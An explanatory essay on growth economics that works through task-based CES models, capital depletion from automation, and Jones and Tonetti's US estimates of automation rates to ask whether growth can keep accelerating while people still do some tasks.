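# Capital-augmenting technological progress and super-exponential growth under incomplete automation

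## How the argument models capital, labour and tasks

Capital-augmenting technological progress lets one unit of capital (a machine, a building, a computer) do more of every task it performs. Some growth models predict that automation, by moving tasks from people to machines, will make the economy's growth rate rise year after year with no upper limit. But automation can go very far and still leave people with a few tasks that the rest of the economy cannot do without. Capital-augmenting progress matters to the long-running question of whether the growth rate can still rise without limit in that case and, if so, what has to be happening to the machines.

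In the models, super-exponential growth under incomplete automation requires both that machines keep improving and that automation keeps speeding up. Tasks that still need people may otherwise hold growth back. Charles Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He thinks growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. Simple algebra is enough to turn this intuition into a precise condition.

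### Output, saving and three kinds of growth

A production function relates the quantities of inputs to the quantity of output. It can be written as Y = F(K, L), where Y is a year's output, K is the stock of capital and L is labour. Economists usually assume that doubling both inputs doubles output, and that each extra unit of one input adds less output than the last if the other input is held fixed.

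Labour depends on population, which grows slowly or not at all in most of these models. Capital comes out of output itself. If people save and invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, then

change in K = sY − δK.

If an economy has output of 100 and capital of 300, saves 25% of its output, and loses 5% of its capital a year to wear, it adds 25 units of capital, loses 15, and ends the year with 310, a rise of 3.3%. In general, capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ, where s is the saving rate, Y is output, K is capital and δ is the rate of wear. Capital therefore grows fast when each unit of it produces a lot of output, and some of the extra output is then invested in more capital. Most accounts of very fast growth depend on this feedback loop.

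Exponential growth means a constant percentage rate. At 2% a year, output doubles about every 35 years.

In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. A rate that starts at 2% and doubles every 20 years reaches 32% after 80 years, by which time output is roughly 5,700 times its starting level. That is implausibly large, but output stays finite at every date. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) shows how such a path could arise if machines did every task. Output would then be Y = ZK, where K is capital and Z is the output per unit of capital. If Z improves at a steady rate g, output grows at g + sZ − δ, where s is the share of output invested and δ is the depreciation rate. The sZ term grows exponentially along with Z. The difficult question is whether something similar can happen while people still do some of the work.

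Hyperbolic growth is faster still. If the growth rate is proportional to output and starts at 2%, output doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5, then after another 6.25, and so on, becoming infinite in year 50. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a more general version. If the growth rate equals its starting value g₀ times output (measured relative to its starting level) to the power Φ − 1, with Φ above one, output becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1)g₀) years. For the paper's most extreme calibration, with Φ at 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2%, this is a little over 22 years (the paper prints 23). The paper treats the formula as a rough guide, since its full model has two variables that change over time and takes about 40 years to reach infinite output.

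"Super-exponential" growth covers any path on which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and the rise is "sustained" if the rate has no upper limit. Aghion and colleagues use "Type I growth explosion" for a rate that rises without bound while output stays finite at each date, and "Type II" for infinite output at a finite date. "Explosive growth" is a looser term that often means anything above about 30% a year, rising or not, although Jones and Tonetti use it for the hyperbolic case. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, point out that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. The economy could still follow one of these curves for a while, until a constraint such as land or energy limits growth.

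### Tasks as weak links

Joseph Zeira published an early model of automation in 1998, in which people perform each task until a machine can, and capital performs it from then on. Zeira combined the tasks with a Cobb-Douglas function, which gives each task a fixed share of spending, so both the growth rate and capital's share of income rise as automation spreads. Aghion and colleagues note that this fits the twentieth century badly, since automation continued throughout it while US growth and the capital share stayed roughly stable. Their model keeps the tasks but makes them harder to substitute for one another.

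The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers substitute one task for another. If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, σ is the percentage by which buyers reduce its relative quantity. At σ = 0 they do not reduce it at all, because the tasks are used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is below one, the relative quantity falls by a smaller percentage than the relative price rises, so a task takes a larger share of spending as it becomes scarcer. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, which took a larger share of people's incomes when it was much scarcer.

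With tasks numbered continuously from 0 to 1, and X(i) standing for the output of task i, total output in the Aghion model is

Y = [ ∫ X(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di ]^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is below one, both exponents are negative. A task with very little output therefore adds a very large term to the integral, and the outer exponent turns a large integral into a small Y. A task with enormous output adds almost nothing to the integral, so it cannot make up for low output in other tasks. For example, if σ is one half and the tasks are split into two equal groups, each producing 10 units per task, total output is 10. Raising the first group's output a hundredfold, to 1,000 units per task, raises total output only to 19.8. As the first group's output grows without limit, total output approaches 20. Economists call the low-output tasks that limit the total "weak links".

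The list of tasks is fixed, even though many of today's jobs did not exist a century ago. Jones and Tonetti defend this choice by arguing that, with σ below one, an extra essential task would tend to lower output because it adds another potential bottleneck. They instead treat inventions as new ways of doing existing tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

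### The evidence on σ

Most of the evidence concerns a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects 3,186 estimates of it from 121 studies. Their average is 0.9, close enough to one to make the Cobb-Douglas form, which assumes an elasticity of one, seem a reasonable approximation. But the less precise estimates tended to be larger, as we would expect if researchers and journals prefer positive, statistically significant results. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries, and to studies that use the price of capital as well as wages, lowered it further to 0.3, with 0.6 as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that judgements about best practice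 are subjective and do not present 0.3 as definitive, but an elasticity of one is well outside the interval.

Moving from capital and labour to tasks also favours a low σ. When wages rise, firms can buy more machines for the tasks that machines already do, and they can automate more tasks. An estimate of capital-labour substitution includes both responses, but σ covers only the first, so Jones and Tonetti treat the published estimates as an upper bound on σ. Their baseline is 0.3. If Gechert and colleagues are right about the average, by this reasoning even 0.3 could be too high, though other recent estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite range from 0.4 to 0.7.

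Jones and Tonetti also find that the share of US private business income going to computers as a factor of production rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. If σ were above one, the share should have grown. It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on this evidence, because the share also depends on how many tasks computers do.

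Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, note that investment in information technology has not fallen as a share of GDP in rich countries, which they attribute to the use of computers in more and more tasks. All these figures describe past machines, and a future AI might replace people more easily. A σ of one or more would change the results considerably.

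### From tasks to an aggregate formula

Suppose capital does a fraction b of the tasks and people do the remaining 1 − b. One unit of capital produces Z units of any automated task, and one worker produces H units of any manual task. All tasks count equally and each has diminishing returns, so output is highest when capital K and labour L are each spread evenly across their tasks. Each automated task then gets K/b of capital and produces ZK/b, and each manual task gets L/(1 − b) of labour and produces HL/(1 − b).

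Putting these amounts into the integral gives b tasks of one size and 1 − b of another:

Y = [ b·(ZK/b)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−b)·(HL/(1−b))^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The automated share b appears twice in the first term, once as the number of tasks and once as the thing that divides up the capital. Collecting the powers of b leaves an exponent of 1 − (σ−1)/σ, which is 1/σ. The same step works for 1 − b, and the result is

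Y = [ b^(1/σ)·(ZK)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−b)^(1/σ)·(HL)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Jones and Tonetti reach the same expression as a special case of a richer model, in which Z and H differ from task to task and firms decide when to automate. (They write ψ for the productivity of capital and keep the letter Z for something else, a trap for anyone who reads the papers side by side.)

The formula assumes that firms use capital wherever they can. They will do so only if an automated task produces more output than a manual one, that is, if ZK/b is greater than HL/(1 − b). This condition holds when capital is plentiful and labour is scarce, and it is also the condition for further automation to raise output. Aghion and colleagues give the version without Z and H.

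### Automation and better machines

Jones and Liu use computers to illustrate the difference between a rise in b and a rise in Z, which people often confuse. Having a computer take over a task that a person used to do raises b, while making computers faster at what they already do raises Z. A fall in the price of equally good computers works like a rise in Z, since a given amount of saving then buys more computing.

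In the formula the two changes do quite different things. It helps to move the powers of b inside the brackets and define

effective capital = ZK·b^(−1/(1−σ)),

effective labour = HL·(1−b)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Output is then an ordinary function of effective capital and effective labour. Raising Z is "capital-augmenting" because it increases effective capital and leaves effective labour unchanged. Automation, represented by a rise in b, lowers effective capital and increases effective labour. It is therefore labour-augmenting and "capital-depleting", which Aghion and colleagues call surprising.

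Automation spreads the same stock of capital over more tasks, so each automated task gets less capital. Capital also becomes useful in more tasks, but when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one, this only partly offsets the loss. Labour is spread over fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour, and those are the tasks that were limiting output.

When σ is one half, the formula simplifies to 1/Y = b²/(ZK) + (1−b)²/(HL). The contrast is clearer in an example where half the tasks are automated at first, ZK is 100 and HL is 10, and then either another tenth of all tasks is automated or Z doubles.

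| | Effective capital | Effective labour | Output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 40 | 36.4 | 9% |
| Automated share rises to 0.6 | 278 | 62.5 | 51.0 | 18% |
| Z doubles | 800 | 40 | 38.1 | 5% |

Capital starts out plentiful, so the extra automation raises output by 40%, while making machines twice as good (doubling Z) raises it by 5%. If ZK instead starts at 10, equal to HL, doubling Z raises output by a third. Raising b to 0.6 would then lower output slightly, so firms would not do it.

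The last column matters for what steady growth looks like because automation raises capital's share of income, while better machines lower it. Jones and Liu call this a "tug of war". If the two effects balance, capital's share can stay constant for a long time even though all technical progress takes place in machines.

That possibility bears on a 1961 result by the economist Hirofumi Uzawa, which Jones and Scrimgeour (2004) state precisely in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*. If output per person grows at a constant rate g, and capital and labour each keep a constant, non-zero share of income, then along that path technical progress in the economy as a whole must be equivalent to purely labour-augmenting progress at rate g. Capital accumulates in step with output and labour does not, so technology must augment labour to make up the difference; otherwise the return on an extra unit of capital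 would drift up or down. This holds even in a Cobb-Douglas economy, where any progress can be rewritten as labour-augmenting. Trammell and Korinek, in a 2025 revision of their survey, put labour-augmenting progress in the developed world at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. The theorem applies only to the aggregate, so automation that depletes capital and a rising Z that augments it can offset each other, leaving only labour-augmenting progress.

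### Two ceilings on output

Effective capital and effective labour are also upper limits on output. Both terms inside the brackets of the aggregate formula are positive. Delete the labour term and the bracket gets smaller, and because the outer exponent is negative, the whole expression gets larger. What is left is effective capital, so

Y < ZK·b^(−1/(1−σ)).

This is the capital ceiling, the output that the economy would approach if labour were unlimited. Deleting the capital term instead gives the labour ceiling:

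Y < HL·(1−b)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Output also stays fairly close to the lower ceiling. At σ = 0.3, it is always at least 74% of that ceiling, and it falls to 74% only when the two ceilings are equal.

The labour and capital ceilings respond very differently as automation nears completion. At σ = 0.3, the labour ceiling is 27 times HL when machines do 90% of tasks, about 720 times at 99% and about 19,300 times at 99.9%. A fixed workforce can therefore support enormous output if it concentrates on few enough tasks. Over the same range, the capital ceiling falls from 1.16 times ZK to 1.014 and then 1.001. Spreading capital over more tasks lowers its ceiling by less and less, and near full automation the ceiling is almost exactly ZK.

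If the growth rate of output rises without limit, output will eventually overtake any ceiling whose growth rate stays below a fixed level, such as 10% or 50% a year. Output cannot exceed either ceiling, so the growth rates of both ceilings must also rise without limit.

The labour ceiling's growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of H (workers' productivity at manual tasks) and L (the number of workers), plus x/(1 − σ), where x is the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining manual tasks that firms automate each year. At σ = 0.3, the last term is 1.43x. If H and L grow at modest rates, a constant x gives only constant growth, and the ceiling's growth rate rises without limit only if x does.

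Growth in Z and K raises the capital ceiling, while automation lowers it by spreading capital across more tasks. The ceiling's growth is harder to judge because K is built from output, so saving might at first seem enough to make capital keep pace even if machines never improved.

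## Better machines on a fixed set of tasks, and the US record since 1950

Suppose machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do but never take over another one, so Z rises while the automated share b stays fixed. The labour ceiling then rises only if there are more workers or if workers get better at manual tasks, and output cannot exceed it however fast the machines improve.

Capital's share of income determines how soon growth slows down. In a competitive economy, an input's share of income equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. So

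growth of output = capital's share × growth of effective capital + labour's share × growth of effective labour.

When σ is below one, better machines lower capital's share of income. The ratio of capital's income to labour's equals the ratio of effective capital to effective labour, raised to the power −(1 − σ)/σ. At σ = 0.3 that power is −7/3, so when effective capital grows 1% more than effective labour, the income ratio falls by about 2.3%.

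In an example economy, capital starts with 35% of income (the US average since 1950), effective capital grows by 4% a year, and effective labour does not grow.

| Years from the start | Effective capital | Capital's share of income | Growth of output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 35% | 1.4% a year | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 18% | 0.7% | 1.11 |
| 25 | 2.7 | 5% | 0.2% | 1.18 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 0.6% | 0.02% | 1.20 |
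| Limit | infinite | 0% | 0% | 1.20 |

After 50 years, effective capital is seven times as large but output is only 20% higher, and nearly all the gain comes in the first 25 years. If effective capital grew by 40% a year instead, output would approach the same ceiling within a few years and then stall. If the workforce grows or people slowly improve at manual tasks, growth settles at the sum of those two rates instead of zero.

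Jones and Tonetti describe the same limit for an economy in which capital can never do the last 5% of tasks. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. They call this Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, who observed that services with stagnant productivity take up a growing share of total spending as everything else gets cheaper.

### Infinitely productive software and cognitive work

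The distance to the ceiling depends only on σ and on the share of costs that the improving tasks account for. In the task integral, each group of tasks contributes one part of the total, and that part, as a fraction of the whole, equals the group's share s of total costs. If the group becomes infinitely productive, its part falls to zero. What remains is 1 − s of the original integral. Applying the outer exponent, Jones and Tonetti find that output is multiplied by

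(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

With s at 35% and σ at 0.3, this gives the 20% in the table. Even if s is 95%, output rises only 3.6-fold.

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If software became infinitely productive at everything it now does, GDP would rise by about 0.9% at σ = 0.3, by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by 6% at σ = 0.75. For a small group of tasks, the gain is roughly σ/(1 − σ) times the group's cost share. The gain becomes infinite as σ reaches one, when no task is essential.

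Jones and Tonetti's more speculative example covers all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of that share pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one third. Infinite productivity in those tasks would raise GDP by 19% at σ = 0.3 (they report 18%) and by 50% at σ = 0.5, and would more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

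These figures assume that the output of every other task stays the same. That is reasonable for software but a strong assumption for cognitive work, because the people who do that work now would be free to do something else. If they could all move into the remaining manual tasks and do them as well as the people already there, labour in those tasks would double, and at σ = 0.3 GDP would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. The extra gain comes from automation concentrating labour on fewer tasks, not from the machines being infinitely good. Either way, the gain happens only once, so it cannot keep the growth rate rising.

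By the same arithmetic, a fall in productivity at a few tasks can change output far more than a proportional rise. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) describes an example from the newer, November 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, concerning tasks worth 1% of GDP. A tenfold rise in productivity at those tasks raises output by less than 1%, but a tenfold fall immediately cuts output by 68%. The 68% figure matches a σ of 0.2. At 0.3, the fall would be 39%.

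### Computers' share of income

Computers are the closest real example of machines whose productivity has soared. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computers' share of US income has fallen since 2000, from 4.3% to 3.0%, which is the direction the fixed-task case predicts.

But the share has fallen far too little for the fixed-task case to be the whole explanation. At σ = 0.3, if computers had been used only for the same tasks, a drop of that size would mean that their output at those tasks had risen by only 17% relative to the output of the economy. If their output had outgrown the economy by even 10% a year, the share would now be below 0.1%. So either computers took over many new tasks or σ is much closer to one than most of the evidence suggests. I.T. has spread so widely since 2000 that the first explanation seems at least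 partly right, but telling the two apart requires a measure of b.

### Measuring automation with a language model

No statistical agency records the fraction of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches for sources and compiles reports. They first asked it for a list of at least 100 tasks that had been essential to an industry since 1950 and that people could in principle do. For motor vehicles, their examples include engine assembly and windscreen installation. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did in various years. The unweighted average of these fractions across tasks is b.

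By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share done by people therefore fell from 67% to 19%, an automation rate of 1.7% a year. The rate was 1.6% in retail trade and 4.2% in computer manufacturing.

Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". In their January 2026 version, they went further and called ChatGPT's estimates the key "weak link" in their results. The instructions they print for motor vehicles still refer to the "fraction of farms" that had automated each task, presumably left over from the agriculture version. Slides from January 2026 list Google's Gemini as a robustness check. They also plan to repeat the queries many times to get standard errors, but the March 2026 version has none.

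The rest of the accounting uses conventional data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics provides output, capital, labour and income shares for private business from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti also examine agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software from 1987 to 2017.

### How fast machines have improved

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra capital and labour. It averaged 1.2% a year in US private business.

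Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth of 1.2% a year between the two terms that multiply capital and labour in the aggregate formula. The labour term includes both people's productivity at manual tasks and the effect of concentrating them on fewer tasks. It can be calculated from output per unit of labour and labour's income share, and it grew by 2.3% a year. TFP growth is the average of growth in the two terms, weighted by income shares of 65% for labour and 35% for capital, so the capital term must have fallen by about 1.0% a year.

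That result is surprising, because the microchip was invented during this period. Capital depletion explains it, but showing why takes a few more steps.

At σ = 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% raises the labour term by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. This is slightly more than the term's entire growth. What remains, about −0.1% a year, has to cover people's improvement at manual tasks and also what might be called general productivity, which multiplies the output of all tasks alike. (General productivity includes better product quality, for example, or a worse allocation of resources among firms.) Jones and Tonetti then use the identity

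TFP growth = general productivity growth + people's improvement + capital's share × machines' lead,

where machines' lead is the number of percentage points a year by which machines' productivity at their tasks outgrows people's productivity at theirs. The first two items add up to −0.1%, so the third must supply 1.3 points, and dividing by capital's share of 35% gives a lead of about 3.6 points a year after allowing for rounding. This is a lower bound. In the individual industries, the bound ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

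The claim that people have barely improved since 1950 leaves out gains from better education, which the official data count as additional labour input rather than TFP. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate today would be much better than one from 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer.

The capital term falls by 1.0% a year in the data because better machines and general productivity growth raise it by about 3.5% a year, while automation lowers it by 4.5%. Firms automate 1.7% of the remaining manual tasks each year. If those tasks use an average amount of labour, they account for 1.7% of labour costs, or 1.1% of all income. Machines cost the same as workers at the moment of switching, so capital worth 1.1% of income, or 3.2% of all capital, has to move to the newly automated tasks. Dividing 3.2% by 1 − σ, as in the formula for effective capital, gives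 the 4.5% fall.

This depletion is larger than the simple aggregate formula implies. If machines were equally good at every automated task, the rise in b from 33% to 81% would lower the capital term by only about 1.8% a year. In Jones and Tonetti's richer model, machines are generally worse at newly automated tasks, so these tasks require a lot of capital.

A method different from Jones and Tonetti's also points to a shrinking capital term. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, starts with averages for the US private sector from 1987 to 2021. Capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7% a year, while wages rose by 0.9% a year relative to the rental price of capital. For neither the capital term nor the labour term to have fallen, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour would have to be above 1.38, or above 1.72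 for the years since 2004. Young estimates the elasticity at about one half. At that value, these averages imply that the capital term fell by roughly 0.9% a year, close to Jones and Tonetti's figure.

Unmeasured growth could eliminate the fall at an elasticity of one half only if TFP had grown 1.2% a year since 2004 instead of the measured 0.3%, and Young considers an error of that size implausible. Using data on 61 industries, Young also finds strong statistical evidence that the capital and labour terms trade off against each other, as they would if tasks were passing from people to machines.

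It follows that the aggregate capital term is a poor guide to progress in machines. It can fall for decades while Z rises quickly.

### What automation adds, and when

Jones and Tonetti's equations imply that smooth automation adds nothing to TFP at the moment of switching. A firm switches a task from workers to machines once the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. In the numbers above, automation raises the labour term by 2.4% a year and lowers the capital term by 4.5%. Weighted by income shares of 65% and 35%, each effect comes to 1.6 percentage points, so they cancel.

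In the earlier worked example, automating another tenth of all tasks raised output by 40%. Machines would already have been far cheaper than people at those tasks, but firms had been unable to use them. A sudden invention might produce such a jump, but Jones and Tonetti's result covers only gradual change, in which productivity, wages and the cost of capital all move smoothly.

The benefit of gradual automation comes later. If a worker and a machine can do a task at the same cost today, and the machine's productivity grows 3.6 points a year faster than the worker's, then after 20 years the machine will do the task for about half of what the worker would cost, assuming wages and rental prices stay the same. Whether to credit that saving to automation or to better machines is partly a matter of definition. Jones and Tonetti compare it to asking how much of economic growth comes from new firms.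 Apple and Google contributed almost nothing in their first year, but an enormous amount if all their later growth is counted.

To capture the later gains, Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and people improved at their historical rates. This applies the fixed-task case to US data. Capital's income share, which actually rose to 42% by 2023, would have fallen to practically zero. Because the TFP identity weights machines' lead by that share, the lead would have contributed less and less.

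If no more tasks had been automated, annual TFP growth would have been at least 1.0 percentage point lower, a loss of 87% of the total. Over 73 years, TFP would have risen by about 12% instead of 140%. Most of the benefit of better machines therefore depended on automating more tasks.

For individual industries, Jones and Tonetti freeze automation in 1987, which leaves less time for losses to build up. At least half of TFP growth disappears in motor vehicles, retail trade and software, but only 20% in computers. TFP in the computer industry grew by 12.8% a year, and up to 9.0 percentage points of that could be general productivity growth or improvement in workers, neither of which depends on automation. In agriculture, where they freeze automation in 1950, the loss is 28%. Capital's share is high there, so it takes longer to shrink.

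Jones and Tonetti acknowledge a weakness in the counterfactual. If firms could not have automated anything more after 1950, inventors would presumably have worked on different things, and machines would have improved at a different rate. The 87% is therefore an accounting result, not a prediction of what a ban on automation would have done.

Other ways of attributing growth give different results. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half". In Young's best-fitting model, the reallocation of tasks accounts for only a sixth of TFP growth, or at most a third, but in the second-best model it could account for all of it. Young's figures are not directly comparable with the 87%, because they separate the reallocation itself from underlying improvements in capital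 and labour and don't measure how much those improvements would have contributed without reallocation.

### How firm the numbers are

The estimates for private business change a great deal with the assumptions:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General productivity growth plus people's improvement (at most) | 0.4% a year | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
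| Machines' lead over people (at least) | 2.2 points a year | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost if automation stops in 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | left blank |

The loss can exceed 100% because, at σ = 0.5, everything except machines' lead lowers productivity, so TFP would have fallen without further automation.

A different σ changes the size of the results but not their overall pattern. Halving the automation rate nearly eliminates them. Machines' lead drops to 0.1 points, and almost all TFP growth could then come from general productivity gains or people getting better at their work. Jones and Tonetti leave the last cell of the table blank, but with a lead that small, the minimum loss from freezing automation could be only a few per cent of TFP growth. For software, the lower bound on machines' lead becomes negative.

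The estimates are this sensitive because they depend on the automation rate divided by 1 − σ and then by capital's share. With σ at 0.3, each tenth of a point in the automation rate moves the estimated lead by about 0.4 points. The lower bound reaches zero at an automation rate of roughly 0.8% a year.

If b was 33% in 1950 and the true automation rate was half the estimate, machines would have been doing 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%. It is hard to be confident that a language model, or anyone else, can distinguish 64% from 81%, because the share depends heavily on how a job is divided into tasks and on what counts as a machine doing a task when a person is still present.

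The published results have already changed considerably. In their January slides, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 and reported that freezing automation would have eliminated 134% of TFP growth, while halving the automation rate would have eliminated 45%. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, gives σ as 0.2, which is consistent with the 68% loss in the November version. With the March data, a σ of 0.2 would put machines' lead at about 2.9 points a year.

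The bounds also depend on which tasks firms automate first. Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the typical task that people still do. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and the reverse. For example, people evolved to see well and use their hands skilfully, but not to do long division. Tasks that people do slowly use a lot of labour, so if machines do them well, firms have a strong reason to automate them early.

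If the assumption is wrong, the bounds fail. For example, if newly automated tasks use only half as much labour as the average manual task, that affects the calculation as much as halving the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti's own examples give some reason to doubt the assumption. The work they think people will probably keep for decades includes running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building, which both take plenty of labour. A few such cases do not refute an assumption about averages, but the support for it so far is a plausible story about comparative advantage. Jones and Tonetti describe the assumption as testable and hope that others will test it.

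However, Jones and Tonetti mention that Jones and Liu used industry data to estimate machines' average productivity at their tasks in manufacturing and found little growth since 1960. The two estimates differ in their assumptions as well as their data, because Jones and Liu treat people's productivity as constant and assume that automation and better machines are the only sources of productivity growth. Still, machines improved quickly at their tasks under one version of the task model and hardly at all under the other, so 3.6 points a year is best taken as a provisional estimate.

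The estimated pace of automation was fairly even, at about 1.6% a year from 1950 to 1975, 1.9% from 1975 to 2000 and 1.7% since then. Bayesian Investor objects to projecting this trend forward, since the data end between 2017 and 2023 and would barely reflect the arrival of general-purpose AI. This is a fair criticism of forecasts that rely on the trend, but it doesn't affect the account of the past.

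## Automating a constant share of the remaining tasks each year

Automating more tasks raises the labour ceiling even if workers don't become more numerous or better at their tasks. If firms automate the same fraction x of the remaining manual tasks each year, people's share of all tasks shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this share was 19% in US private business in 2023. Starting from there, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year would leave people with about 7% of tasks after 50 years and 2.5% after a century.

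If firms automated a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, the share of all tasks newly automated would fall from 0.38% in the first year to about 0.05% a year a century later. The effect on growth does not fade, because each remaining manual task accounts for a growing share of total costs.

### Steady growth from automation alone

If Z, H and L are fixed, the labour ceiling rises at rate x/(1 − σ). With σ = 0.3 and x = 2%, that is about 2.9% a year.

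Two points of this growth come from spreading the same workers over 2% fewer tasks each year, which raises the output of each manual task by 2%. The other 0.9 points arise because manual tasks also become a smaller share of all tasks, and the machines' plentiful output can substitute for them a little. If firms had to combine tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), only the first effect would remain and the ceiling would rise by 2% a year. At σ = 0.5, it would rise by 4%.

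Output follows the labour ceiling only if capital keeps up. Near full automation output cannot exceed ZK, so capital cannot grow faster than sZ − δ for long, where s is the share of output saved and δ is the rate of wear. "Enough saving" therefore means

sZ − δ > x/(1 − σ).

With saving of 25%, wear of 5% and half a unit of output per unit of capital (Z = 0.5), the left-hand side is 7.5%, which is above 2.9%. Capital and output then grow at 2.9%, and the capital stock settles at about 3.2 years' output. Capital's share of income is ZK/Y raised to the power −(1 − σ)/σ, or 34%.

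Aghion and colleagues derived this steady path and simulated it from a starting point with no automation. Capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at about a third, so people still earn about two thirds of income while doing a share of tasks that shrinks toward zero. Industries that were automated early, such as farming, shrink as a share of GDP because their prices fall, and capital's share holds up only because firms keep automating more tasks.

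Population growth would raise total output faster but would leave growth per person at x/(1 − σ), plus any improvement in H.

The result changes if automation is too fast for saving to supply enough capital. In the example, an x above 5.25% would raise the labour ceiling by more than 7.5% a year. Capital could not keep up, so firms would leave people doing some tasks that machines could do, and growth would be limited to 7.5% a year. Capital's share would then tend to one.

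### Adding better machines

Now let Z rise by 5% a year, starting from the 2.9% path in an economy that is already close to full automation.

| Years from the start | Capital's share of income | Growth of output | Output relative to an economy with fixed Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 4.5% a year | 1.00 |
| 10 | 13% | 3.6% | 1.13 |
| 20 | 4% | 3.1% | 1.17 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 1.19 |
| Limit | 0% | 2.9% | 1.19 |

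Growth jumps at first, then returns to its original rate. If machines improve by 5% a year forever, the economy ends up 19% richer than it would have been, and most of that gain arrives within 20 years. Doubling the rate of improvement to 10% would produce the same gain sooner, because the labour ceiling on output rises by 2.9% a year regardless of Z and better machines only move output closer to it.

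The table assumes that people keep saving a quarter of their income regardless of what their savings earn. But by year 10 a unit of capital would earn about 4.3% a year, less than it loses to wear, and savers would presumably cut back. If they instead adjust their saving to keep capital's earnings per unit constant, capital's share falls by about (1 − σ) times the growth rate of Z, or 3.5% a year here, and halves every 20 years. The share still tends to zero, and long-run growth is still 2.9%.

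Better machines permanently raise growth where saving would otherwise be too low. With x at 6%, the labour ceiling rises by 8.6% a year, but if Z stayed at 0.5, growth would be limited to 7.5%. Raising Z by about 9% is enough for growth to reach 8.6%. As Trammell and Korinek point out, steady improvement in machines will eventually satisfy any fixed saving requirement. Once it has, growth settles at 8.6%. With σ below one, then, improving machines are not sufficient for super-exponential growth, even alongside steady automation.

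### When automation and better machines balance

Capital's share goes to zero in the table partly because the aggregate formula uses a simplification in which machines are equally good at every task they do. Near full automation, a newly automated task therefore needs hardly any capital, so capital depletion fades and nothing offsets the rise in Z.

Jones and Liu let machines' productivity differ from task to task. They find that the opposing effects of automation and better machines on the capital share can eventually balance, keeping it constant while people still do a good part of the work.

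A simple version of this balance follows from the assumptions behind Jones and Tonetti's US estimates, under which automation depletes capital at x/(1 − σ) times the ratio of labour's share of income to capital's. Better machines exactly offset that depletion when

growth of Z = x/(1 − σ) × labour's share / capital's share.

With Z growing at 5%, x at 2% and σ at 0.3, labour must earn 1.75 times as much as capital, which puts capital's share at 36%. If the share were lower, the newly automated tasks would take up a larger fraction of the capital stock, effective capital would fall behind effective labour, and capital's share would rise again. Capital's share therefore returns to 36% as long as x stays constant.

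Along this path, each machine improves by 5% a year and workers do not improve at any task. In the aggregate production function, the term that multiplies capital stays constant because depletion cancels the improvement in machines, while the term that multiplies labour grows by 2.9% a year. Aggregate data alone would therefore show purely labour-augmenting progress, as Uzawa's theorem requires.

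Growth is 2.9% a year here, the same as in the table. How good machines are at the tasks they take over affects the level of output and who earns the income, but not the long-run growth rate.

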